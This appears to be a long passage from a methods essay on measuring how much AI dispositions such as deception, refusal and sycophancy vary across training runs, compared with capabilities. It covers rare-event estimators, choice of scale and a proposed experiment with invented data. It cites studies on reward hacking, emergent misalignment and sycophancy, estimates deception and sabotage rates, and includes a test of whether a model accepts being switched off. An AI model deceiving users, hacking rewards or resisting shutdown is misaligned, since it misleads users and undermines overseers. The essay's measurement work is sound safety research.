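The correction doesn't help when there are no events, because every product in the sum is zero. It also needs plenty of data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, corrected intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group of questions gave accurate intervals at every test size.

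### Testing whether runs differ in a rare rate

A similar model can show whether training runs differ. The beta-binomial model assumes that each run has its own true rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The run's count of events is then binomial at that rate. The average rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance of the counts is

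nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

The first part is ordinary binomial noise. The correlation ρ measures how similar two responses are because they come from the same run. If ρ is zero, the runs all have the same rate.

Suppose a team trains ten assistants that differ only in seed and collects 1,000 responses from each, one per prompt:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
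|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | 4 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 7 |

The average count is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Binomial noise alone would give the counts a variance of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, but their actual variance is 33.6. The squared deviations from 10 add up to 302, and dividing by 9.9 gives a chi-square value of 30.5. If the runs had equal rates, a value this large would occur about once in 2,800 experiments.

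Setting 33.6 equal to 9.9 × (1 + 999ρ) gives ρ = 0.0024. The between-run spread is √(μ(1 − μ)ρ), or 0.49 percentage points, about half the average rate. A maximum-likelihood fit gives about 0.45 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so ten runs are enough to show that a spread exists but not to measure it precisely.

The model also improves the estimates for individual runs. With α ≈ 4.2 and β ≈ 413, the estimated true rate of a run with x events is (α + x)/(α + β + 1,000). For run 5 this is 1.8% instead of the observed 2.1%, and for run 7 it is 0.5% instead of 0.3%. Both estimates move toward the mean because the most extreme runs are usually extreme partly by chance.

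With 100 responses per run, the same true spread would raise the variance of the counts only 24% above binomial noise, and ten runs would rarely be enough to detect that increase.

Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian version of the model assumes that α + β is probably around 1, which suits groups of questions that vary widely in difficulty. For a behavior with a 1% rate, this would mean that nearly all runs almost never deceive and a few almost always do. The invented runs have α + β ≈ 417, so a team should allow for a much wider range of values in advance. The binomial part of the model can overstate the noise when all runs answer the same prompts, so the team should check the result with Jordan's estimator.

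### Estimators for events too rare to sample

Direct sampling takes about a million responses to catch ten cases of a one-in-100,000 event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that such events still matter, since ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Several methods try to estimate these probabilities with far fewer responses.

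One method estimates the probability of a rare behavior in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how often models write extremely long responses. A small helper model turns random numbers into 40-token prompts. The procedure keeps the tenth of the prompts that led to the longest responses, makes new prompts by slightly changing the random numbers behind them, and discards any new prompt whose response is too short for that stage's cutoff. It repeats this until enough responses reach the target length, then multiplies together the shares of prompts that passed each stage to get the estimate.

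For one Nemotron model, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 637 tokens. Among prompts whose responses reached that length, the top tenth reached 1,267 tokens. Among prompts that reached 1,267 tokens, 93% led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, based on 2,800 responses.

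Direct sampling would have worked almost as well here, since 2,800 responses at that rate contain about 26 events. The method is more useful for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated a rate of 0.034% from 3,700 responses, while direct sampling of the same number would have found about one event.

Changing the helper model moved the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. When the Nemotron model acted as its own helper, the estimate was 54.5% instead of 0.93%. The helper determines which prompts the test draws, so a new helper changes what the method estimates. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as controlled comparisons on fixed prompts, not as rates that users would encounter. They also checked four estimates against direct sampling, and each estimate, averaged over five repeats, fell within the direct method's 95% interval. They don't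 claim that the method is accurate at probabilities too low to check this way.

Liu, Didier and colleagues apply a related idea to the responses to a single prompt. Their method pauses many partial responses at checkpoints, copies the ones that seem to be heading toward the event and drops some of the others. Each partial response carries a weight, which the method adjusts at every checkpoint to keep the total probability the same. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the partial responses, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

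Importance sampling draws responses from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then weights each response by its original probability divided by its altered one. A response that the alteration makes 50 times as likely counts as a fiftieth of a response. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and demonstrate it on a tiny model that writes children's stories, estimating how often its stories are very hard to read.

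Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each of several hundred prompts, they estimate the probability that a response shows the behavior. They then use the ten highest probabilities to fit a straight line relating log n to −log(−log Q), where Q is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the top prompt in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in n, the top prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 4.6% and the top prompt in 100,000 will have 13%.

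When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That accuracy is impressive for a warning system but far too coarse to detect a twofold difference between training runs. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts have the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues didn't test how well the method works when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

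Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Which estimator scored best depended on whether the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

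In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for a related task, producing realistic examples of a rare behavior with little compute. They sampled 50 million responses from a small Qwen model to each of 20 prompts and labeled them for seven behaviors, such as profanity. This gave them reliable estimates of the true rates, because 500 events keep the relative standard error below 5%. No method they tested both used little compute and matched the model's real distribution. Writing a special system prompt took little compute but produced unrepresentative examples, and fine-tuning on real examples matched this approach only after about a million uses of the model. An unfaithful method can also make importance sampling unreliable, because the method may almost never produce some forms of the behavior.

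An experimenter may use such an estimator to compare runs if every run gets prompts from the same source, with the same helper model and the same random choices in its setup. The helper should never be the run being measured. The experimenter should also check the estimator against direct sampling on some of the runs, using a milder version of the event that is common enough to count. Repeating the estimate several times on each run shows how much of the apparent spread between runs is noise from the estimator. An estimator can double every run's rate without changing the ratios between runs, but it creates false differences if it returns zero for only some of them.

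### Matching a rare disposition with a rare success

To compare a rare disposition fairly with a capability, the capability test should have an equally low success rate and use the same number of responses. If the models deceive in 1% of responses, the test should consist of problems that they solve in about 1% of attempts. Both scores then have about the same noise, the same room to rise or fall, and the same risk of zero counts. An exam on which the models score 50% would differ in all three respects.

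The problems need free-form answers, so that guessing rarely succeeds. The team should choose them with pilot runs and then confirm the solve rate with new attempts. A problem that pilot models solve 5% of the time has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 20 attempts, so problems chosen because no pilot attempt solved them are often easier than the pilot results suggest.

The events for both behaviors should also be spread similarly over their prompts. If every run solves the same 10 problems out of 1,000 every time and never solves the rest, the success rate is 1% but can't show any variation between runs. Deception that has a 1% chance on every prompt would look more sensitive just because its prompts leave more room for change. The pilot runs can show how concentrated each behavior is on particular prompts.

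Suppose the ten assistants from the table also attempt 1,000 hard problems each and solve 9, 12, 7, 13, 10, 8, 14, 11, 6 and 10 of them. The average is again 1%, but the variance of the counts is 6.7, less than the 9.9 expected from noise. The best estimate of the between-run spread is therefore zero, although the data are compatible with a spread of up to about 0.3 percentage points. Because the deception and problem-solving scores have nearly equal noise, the team can compare their variances directly with the Pitman-Morgan test. It gives p ≈ 0.03, which is moderate evidence that deception varies more between these runs than problem-solving does.

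For a behavior with a rate of 0.1%, the same design would need about ten times as many responses from every run. An alternative that needs fewer responses is to make deception more tempting and the problems easier until both rates reach a few percent. The result then applies to those conditions, and the spread could differ when the temptation is weaker. If the two rates can't be matched, the comparison depends more on the choice of scale, such as percentage points or log-odds.

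## Putting capability and disposition changes on one scale

Suppose a new training run lowers the share of algebra problems that an assistant solves from 80% to 78%, and raises the share of responses in which it deceives users from 2% to 4%. Which behavior changed more depends on the measure:

| Measure | Algebra | Deception | Deception's change ÷ algebra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 2 | 1 |
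| Relative change in solved problems and deceptive responses | 2.5% | 100% | 40 |
| Relative change in unsolved problems and honest responses | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Change divided by √(p(1 − p)) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.12 | 0.71 | 5.9 |

If an experimenter can't match the two base rates, the choice of measure can decide the result.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

Comparing changes in percentage points treats a point as equivalent at every rate. If deception averages 2% across runs, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 14 points, even if each run's model deceives either always or never. At an average of 80%, the limit is 40 points. Rare behaviors therefore tend to look more stable across runs when changes are measured in points.

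The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, corrects for this by measuring spread relative to the average. (It is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio that Madaan and colleagues reported.) It assumes that zero means a complete absence of the behavior and that spread grows in proportion to the average. That suits the weights of mice and elephants, but a rate can count either a behavior or its absence, and both are equally valid. Deception looks forty times as sensitive as algebra if we count deceptive responses and solved problems, but a fifth as sensitive if we count honest responses and unsolved problems.

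Biologists have a similar problem when they compare how much different traits vary. Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020), in *On the use of the coefficient of variation*, argue that dividing by the mean can't make plasticity, a trait's response to its environment, comparable across traits and environments. The division corrects for the size of the trait but not for the factor that causes the variation. Sensitivity to training poses the same problem, but scoring both behaviors on the same runs at least holds the cause constant.

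Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so switching from deceptive to honest responses only flips the sign of a change. The slope of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives a simple conversion for small spreads:

spread in log-odds ≈ σ/(p(1 − p)) = σ/p + σ/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the coefficient of variation of the behavior plus that of its absence. In the earlier example of ten assistants, deception had a between-run spread of 0.49 percentage points around a rate of 1%, or about 0.5 in log-odds. An exam with an average score of 80% would need a spread of 8 percentage points to match that.

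Item response theory gives a reason to prefer the log-odds scale. It models the log-odds of success on a question as a(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is a slope, so a given gain in ability adds the same amount at every difficulty. But this holds for single questions, and most scores are averages over many. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on half of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, and training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every question. The average rises from 50% to 52.4%, a change of only 0.10 in log-odds. If deception had a 50% chance on every prompt, the same shift would change the log-odds of its average by the full 0.5, and deception would look about five times as sensitive. The experimenter can avoid this by sampling several responses to each prompt and estimating the shift for each prompt separately.

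Log-odds also exaggerate chance differences near zero. A run with no events has log-odds of minus infinity, so analysts often add half an event to the count of each outcome. With that correction, going from zero to one deceptive response in 1,000 is a change of 1.1, nine times the change in algebra from 80% to 78%. It is safer to subtract the measurement noise in percentage points first, then convert the remaining spread to log-odds.

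False alarms have the opposite effect. If true deception doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, its log-odds rise by 0.69. A judge that catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless responses would report about 1.1% and 1.2%, and the log-odds would rise by only 0.09. The measured change would still be about 0.1 percentage points, almost the same as the true change.

### Dividing by a standard deviation

Cohen's d, a common effect size in psychology and medicine, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation. Using it to compare a capability change with a disposition change assumes that a standard deviation is a comparable unit for both. The result also depends on which standard deviation the experimenter uses.

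The standard deviation of single yes-or-no responses is √(p(1 − p)), which gives the 0.05 and 0.12 in the table. Two proposals for measuring the spread of bounded scores lead to the same denominator. *Coefficients of Variation in Variables with Bounded Scales* (2017) divides the standard deviation by the square root of the product of the mean's distances to the two limits. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) divides the spread by the largest spread possible at that mean. With many runs, that maximum is √(p(1 − p)), reached when every run scores either 0% or 100%. The square of the ratio is ρ, the correlation in the beta-binomial model. This measure stays finite for rare behaviors, but it compares the spread with an extreme that real training runs rarely approach.

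Dividing by the standard deviation across runs hides the sensitivity that the experiment should detect. Suppose a fine-tune changes algebra and deception by 2 points each, and the between-run standard deviations are 0.5 points for algebra and 2 points for deception. Then d is 4 for algebra and 1 for deception. Deception looks less affected because it varies more between seeds, but that variation is itself sensitivity to training details. This version of d is useful for checking whether a deliberate change has a larger effect than a new seed.

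The share of variance due to the seed has a related weakness, because it depends on what else the experimenter varied. Suppose an exam score has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds and 1 point across data recipes. The seed then accounts for half of the variance. If a disposition has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds and 9 points across recipes, the seed accounts for only a tenth, although it moves the disposition three times as far as the exam score.

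Genetics has a reversal of this kind. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, heritability (the share of a trait's variance that comes from genes) is typically 50% or more for mature size and lowest for traits tied to fitness, such as fertility. Yet genetic variation relative to the mean is typically higher for the fitness traits. Fertility also varies a great deal for non-genetic reasons, so genes can have a large effect on it and still account for a small share of its variance.

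### Reference spread

A more informative yardstick is how much the same score varies among models that developers deliberately trained differently. Heineman and colleagues used this idea to find which benchmarks help a developer choose a data recipe. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and worst models' scores by how much one model's score fluctuated late in training. This signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked two data recipes in the same order as larger models did. The gap or the fluctuation alone explained little.

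To measure sensitivity instead, an experimenter can turn the ratio upside down and change both parts:

relative sensitivity = between-run spread/spread across data recipes.

A value of 0.1 means that a new seed typically changes the score a tenth as much as a new recipe does. Any linear change of units cancels, so a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 and the same ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 100 give the same result.

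The spread across recipes should be measured as a standard deviation, because the gap between the best and worst models grows as more models are added. Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 measures of spread and chose the gap, but the standard deviation divided by the mean predicted almost as well.

The between-run spread should come from separate training runs. Heineman and colleagues instead used late checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. To check this shortcut, they trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also varied more across those runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). But their 30 benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or programming, so the shortcut may not work for dispositions.

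In Chang and colleagues' study of one disposition, refusal, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the refusal rate, and rerunning the two stages of training accounted for the other 51%. The relative sensitivity is therefore √(51/49), or about 1.0 with wide uncertainty, so rerunning both stages changed the refusal rate about as much as switching to another recipe.

The ratio also has statistical drawbacks. Differences between recipes include some between-run variance, which the experimenter has to subtract. Comparing two behaviors requires four estimated spreads instead of two, so with ten runs and ten recipes, the 95% factor rises from 2.0 to roughly 2.6.

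### How the reference models can decide the answer

Dividing by reference spread assumes that the deliberate differences between the reference models are about equally relevant to both behaviors. In the opening example, three sets of reference models might give these results:

| What differs between the reference models | Spread in algebra | Spread in deception | Algebra's 2 points ÷ spread | Deception's 2 points ÷ spread |
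|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data recipe | 5 points | 4 points | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model size | 20 points | 4 points | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Amount of deceptive dialogue in the data | 1 point | 8 points | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Deception looks slightly more sensitive than algebra with the first set, five times as sensitive with the second, and an eighth as sensitive with the third.

A reversal like this appears in Heineman and colleagues' results. They compared the noise of four sizes of OLMo 2 with the gaps among other open models trained with similar computing power. At the smallest size, the noise was 2.5% of the gap on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, and 6.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 12% and 6.7%, so HellaSwag went from less noisy than MMLU Pro to noisier, relative to the gaps.

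This reversal came from changes in the gap between the best and worst reference models, not from the noise, which fell by a similar proportion on both benchmarks. The gap shrank from 18% to 3% of the average on HellaSwag, but only from 25% to 14% on MMLU Pro. The larger models scored nearly the same on HellaSwag, so a given amount of noise was larger relative to the differences between them.

Using a reference spread doesn't remove the effect of the scoring method either. With ordinary scoring, Heineman and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9 on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 27.9 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When they instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answers, the ratios were 88.6 and 61.8, so Minerva MATH had the higher ratio.

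An experimenter should therefore choose the reference models before seeing any results and use the same ones for both behaviors. These models should represent choices that a developer might face, including some aimed at skills and some at character. Also reporting the result with a second set of reference models would show how much it depends on the first set.

### Gender stereotypes in BERT

D'Amour and colleagues provided an early contrast between a steady capability and a variable disposition. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained copies of BERT 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy across the 100 models ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%.

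They then tested models on sentences in which a pronoun referred either to a person named by profession or to someone else. The wording always made clear which, so a model didn't need stereotypes to answer. For each profession, they measured how much the model's answer depended on whether the pronoun was male or female, and correlated this with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

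The second range is numerically fifty times as wide as the first, but one is a share of correct answers and the other is a correlation, and there is no natural way to convert between them. The fine-tuning also rewarded accuracy directly but did not constrain the use of stereotypes, so the comparison is between a trained capability and an untrained disposition.

Their other task, judging how similar two sentences are, gives a better comparison because both scores are correlations. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, and their gender associations correlated with the employment figures at about 0.3 to 0.7. The second range is 13 times as wide. Statisticians often stretch correlations near 1 with Fisher's transformation, ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because the same difference is harder to achieve there. On that scale, the second range is still wider, but only four times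 as wide. This comparison still has the imbalance in training.

The pronoun task also has a rough reference range. D'Amour and colleagues note that earlier research found gender correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 across different types of models, so changing only the seed produced about as wide a range as changing the type of model. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the seed, because a range tends to widen with the number of models, and the seed range came from 100 models. Accuracy has no matching reference range.

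They also tested the five pretrained copies on StereoSet, which produces a language-model score and a stereotype score from the same items. Each item offers three ways to fill a gap in a text. One is nonsense, one fits a stereotype and one goes against it. The language-model score measures how well a model avoids the nonsense, and the stereotype score measures how consistently it prefers the stereotype. The stereotype score varied more across the five copies. A score combining the two varied by 3.35 points, more than the spread among the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

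Using the same items and checkpoints removes many of the usual mismatches. But an ideal model scores 100% on the language-model score and 50% on the stereotype score, so a good model's language-model score has less room to vary. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that avoiding nonsense is closer to the pretraining task. StereoSet is therefore better evidence for the claim than the pronoun task, but it doesn't separate dispositions from untrained behavior in general.

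Their F statistics answer another question, which is how much of the variation comes from pretraining. F compares the variance between the five pretrained copies with the variance among fine-tunes of the same copy. With 20 fine-tunes per copy, (F − 1)/20 estimates the pretraining variance as a multiple of the fine-tuning variance, which converts to these shares:

| Score | F | Share of variance from pretraining |
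|---|---|---|
| Pronoun accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 7.91 | 26% |
| Sentence-similarity accuracy | 5.66 | 19% |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 30% |

Multiplying every score by ten would leave F unchanged, so F can't show how large the variation is. Pronoun accuracy has by far the highest F, yet its entire range is half a percentage point. If F were read as a measure of sensitivity, accuracy would seem to be the more sensitive score in one task and the less sensitive in the other.

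### Gaps that vanish on another scale

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The claim that training changes affect dispositions more than capabilities is a claim about an interaction, and many interactions exist on only some scales. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers per hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 kilometers per hour.

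Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the argument for memory research. Recall is only a sign of how much information remains in memory, and nobody knows the curve that relates the two. In a made-up experiment, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. A psychologist would probably conclude that people forget faster in that condition, but this was true under only two of the four possible curves Loftus drew. Forgetting was equally fast in both conditions under the third curve, and slower in that condition under the fourth.

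*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows the same effect in a simulation. The logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two influences and some noise, so the influences do not interact on that scale. The interaction is not significant in an ordinary regression on the logarithm (p = 0.57), but it is significant in the same regression on the raw outcome.

For yes-or-no outcomes, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log probability and log-odds. A researcher who reports an interaction between a training change and a type of behavior should likewise say which scale they used.

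Only crossovers, interactions in which the ranking of the conditions flips, remain under every rescaling that preserves order. Suppose training runs score between 45% and 55% on a capability and between 35% and 65% on a disposition. The disposition score is lower than the capability score at the bottom of the ranges and higher at the top, so the ranking flips. Any order-preserving rescaling applied to both scores will leave the disposition with the wider range, because its range contains the other one. In the opening example, the ranges are 78% to 80% and 2% to 4%. They don't overlap, so the choice of rescaling can make either change the larger one. Matching base rates can therefore give a result that doesn't depend on the scale.

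Such results are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classified only four as clear crossovers.

The four-cell design for trained and untrained behaviors has the same weakness. In its result B, capabilities had a spread of 1 for trained behaviors and 4 for untrained ones, while dispositions had spreads of 2 and 8. Without direct training, the spread is 3 higher for capabilities and 6 higher for dispositions, which suggests that dispositions depend more on direct training. But both spreads are also four times as large, so the difference between the two increases (the interaction) disappears on a logarithmic scale. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable, and the interaction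 is the smallest effect here.

One way around the problem is to count how often a behavior rises or falls, ignoring by how much. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied training that pushes a model to respond similarly to related prompts. Because the effects varied so much, the paper's main result is the share of runs in which misbehavior fell. This was 72% for emergent misalignment and only 25% for sycophancy. These shares don't depend on the scale, because no order-preserving rescaling can turn a fall into a rise. But they don't measure the size of the changes, so they can't show which behavior is more sensitive. For example, one training method reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 19 of 20, but the average reduction was 55 points for reward hacking and 17 for emergent misalignment.

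Where size matters, Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend checking whether the pattern holds on several plausible scales, such as log-odds. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of survey ratings such as life satisfaction, also recommends routinely reporting whether results hold under order-preserving changes of scale. When comparing sensitivities, **a gap is not established if it reverses between defensible scales**. If only its size changes, the gap may still be real, but its size should be reported with the scale used.

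Without the word "defensible", the rule would exclude everything, because one can always invent a scale that reverses a gap between two separate ranges. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that researchers who accept only crossovers would overlook important interactions. They also advise against scales that nobody can interpret. A cube root, for example, might remove an interaction but would make little sense unless the original quantity was a volume. For most comparisons of training runs, points, log-odds and division by a reference spread are enough, provided the experimenter chooses them in advance and can explain what each one means.

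### When harm sets the scale

A company might object that the right scale is how much harm its model does. Suppose its assistant receives a million algebra problems and a million other requests a day. When algebra accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, users get 20,000 more wrong answers a day. When the deception rate on the other requests rises from 2% to 4%, they get 20,000 more deceptive responses a day. If a deceptive response does ten times as much harm as a wrong answer, the change in deception matters ten times as much, and the log-odds are irrelevant.

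Public health has a well-developed version of this view. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer that measured risk relative to people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. In relative terms, smoking had a much larger effect on people without asbestos exposure, multiplying their risk by 21.7, compared with about 4 for exposed people. In absolute terms, it had a larger estimated effect on exposed people, adding 32.9 times the baseline risk, compared with 20.7 times for unexposed people, though this difference could be due to chance.

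The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed a special program to help them stop smoking. The answer depended on how many cancers the program would prevent, so the absolute scale was the right one. On that scale, smoking seemed to add about as many cancers among people exposed to asbestos as among people who weren't, suggesting that a special program was unnecessary.

This view rejects Loftus's premise that a rate of correct responses matters only for what it reveals about memory. A rate of deception matters in itself to the people deceived. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept this and don't object to conclusions about the observed rates, but they do object to treating those conclusions as facts about the underlying process.

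The right scale for comparing capand disposition changes depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding which tests to repeat after retraining should weight percentage-point changes by the harm each event would cause. A researcher asking whether dispositions are more sensitive than capabilities to training details shouldn't weight by harm, because a behavior doesn't become more sensitive to the seed when its consequences get worse or more people use the model.

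Even for a company, harm isn't always proportional to the rate. If a single act of sabotage would be a disaster, the expected harm depends on the chance of at least one. With a million opportunities, a rate of one in a million makes that chance 63%, and a rate of two in a million makes it 86%. At a rate of either 2% or 4%, sabotage is practically certain, so an increase of one in a million can matter more than an increase of two percentage points.

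## A complete experiment, worked through with numbers

A university group could test the claim about dispositions without pretraining a model. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and all its results are invented, but many of the planning figures come from real experiments.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released *DataDecide*, a set of 1,050 language models for studying how well small experiments predict which pretraining data is best. They used 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of sources, filters and mixing proportions. One recipe is a public collection called Dolma, and another is Dolma without its Reddit posts. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, with three seeds per size. Only the largest size, 1 billion parameters, has three complete runs per recipe, because they stopped the second and third runs early at the other sizes.

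For their study of refusal, Chang and colleagues post-trained each of those 75 large models with two seeds. The group can start from the resulting 150 public assistants.

### Twelve pairs of behaviors

Each pair sets one narrow capability against one narrow disposition with the same kind of answer.

| | Capability | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding two numbers | Standing by a correct sum when the user objects |
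| 2 | Naming a country's capital | Correcting a user who names the wrong capital |
| 3 | Finding a fact in a short text | Keeping a password secret when asked for it |
| 4 | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Calling a pronoun ambiguous instead of guessing by gender |
| 5 | Working out which bet pays more on average | Choosing the safer of two bets with the same average |
| 6 | Keeping to a word limit | Answering briefly when there is no limit |
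| 7 | Picking the option that fits a description | Picking the option that lets an operator switch it off |
| 8 | Writing a story that contains certain words | Declining a harmful request presented as a story |
| 9 | Explaining how a real device works | Admitting that it doesn't know an invented device |
| 10 | Listing a business plan's weaknesses on request | Mentioning them to a user who hopes for praise |
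| 11 | Including every listed feature in an advertisement | Mentioning a known defect in an advertisement |
| 12 | Summarizing an argument | Mentioning the other side without being asked |

A program can score the first seven pairs, but the last five need a judge. People who expect a gap may unintentionally pick erratic dispositions, so two researchers with opposite expectations should choose six pairs each.

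Most well-known benchmarks are too broad to supply the capabilities for this experiment, although using them would be easier. Developers also have reason to prefer benchmarks with stable scores. Heineman and colleagues recommend benchmarks with high signal and low noise, which is good advice for comparing data recipes. Following it here would mean choosing capabilities partly because they vary little between runs, which would make the dispositions look more sensitive by comparison.

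This is how the group could match three of the pairs:

| | Pair 1: sums | Pair 3: facts and passwords | Pair 8: stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | one operation, one kind of objection | one kind of fact, one kind of request | one genre, one type of harm |
| Direct training | 250 examples each | 250 examples each | 250 examples each, plus those in the shared post-training data |
| Format | a number, read by a program | a word, found by a program | up to 200 words, labeled by a judge |
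| Target base rate | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Adjusted through | number of digits; firmness of the objection | length of the text; persistence of the request | number of required words; how obvious the harm is |

The last row uses the distinction between demands and incentives from "Deciding what counts as one capability and one disposition." Pilot runs show how many digits lower addition accuracy to 30%, and how firmly the user must object before models stand by only 30% of their correct sums. The sums in the disposition test should be easy enough for every run to get right. Pair 8 has a higher target because twelve of the assistants that Chang and colleagues trained refused 70% to 78% of plainly harmful requests.

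To separate how directly a behavior was trained from what type of behavior it is, the group writes two small datasets. Dataset A has 250 examples of each behavior in the odd-numbered pairs, and dataset B has 250 of each behavior in the even-numbered pairs. The group fine-tunes one copy of each of the 150 assistants on A and another copy on B, which gives 300 models. Each behavior is then directly trained in only half of the models, as in the four-cell design in "Matching how directly training shaped each behavior."

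Refusal doesn't fit this scheme well, because about 110,800 of the 866,138 examples in the first stage of the shared post-training are already safety data, and another 250 would make little difference. The group should also count how many first-stage examples involve writing to a specification. If the counts for refusal and story-writing differ by more than a factor of two, pair 8 belongs in the total comparison but not in the matched one. For all pairs, the group should drop test prompts that closely resemble training examples. Chang and colleagues dropped a prompt if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. This filter and a search for exact copies removed 194 of about 6,500 prompts.

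### Responses and the statistical model

Each model answers 1,000 different prompts per behavior, once each, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 24,000 responses per model. At a base rate of 30%, the noise variance is at most 2.1 squared percentage points. For comparison, the variance of the refusal results around each recipe's average was 11.8.

Let y be the score of the model with data recipe r, pretraining run b and post-training seed s:

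y(r,b,s) = μ(r) + B(r,b) + S(r,b,s) + e(r,b,s).

Here μ is the recipe's average, B is the effect of the pretraining run, S is the effect of the post-training seed and e is measurement noise. Someone who repeats the whole of training changes both B and S, so the between-run variance is

σ² = Var(B) + Var(S).

The group estimates it in three steps. First, it averages the two post-training seeds of each pretraining run and calculates the variance of the three averages within each recipe. Call the mean of these variances M₁. Averaging two seeds halves the post-training variance, so the second step puts the other half back. The variance between the two seeds of one pretraining run is half their squared difference. Call its mean M₂. Third, the group subtracts the noise variance of a single model's score, N, which it calculates prompt by prompt with Jordan's estimator from "Separating differences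 between runs from measurement noise." This gives

estimated σ² = M₁ + M₂/2 − N.

The main outcome for each pair is the ratio

R = σ(disposition)/σ(capability),

with both spreads in log-odds. The group calculates R separately with and without direct training and averages the two logarithms. It then averages over the twelve pairs in the same way, so that ratios of 2 and ½ cancel out. As secondary outcomes, it repeats the calculation in percentage points and after dividing each spread by the spread across the 25 recipes. That reference spread is less neutral than it looks, because most of the recipes differ in how much educational text, code or mathematics they contain, and few differ in anything aimed at character.

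### How precise the ratio would be

Three pretraining runs give two degrees of freedom per recipe, because estimating the recipe's average uses up one. The 25 recipes together give 50. With 50 degrees of freedom for each standard deviation in the ratio, the F distribution implies that the true ratio is within a factor of about 1.3 of the observed one, with 95% confidence. Subtracting noise makes the estimate slightly less certain and the second post-training seed makes it slightly more certain, but the factor stays at 1.3 with variances like those in the refusal study.

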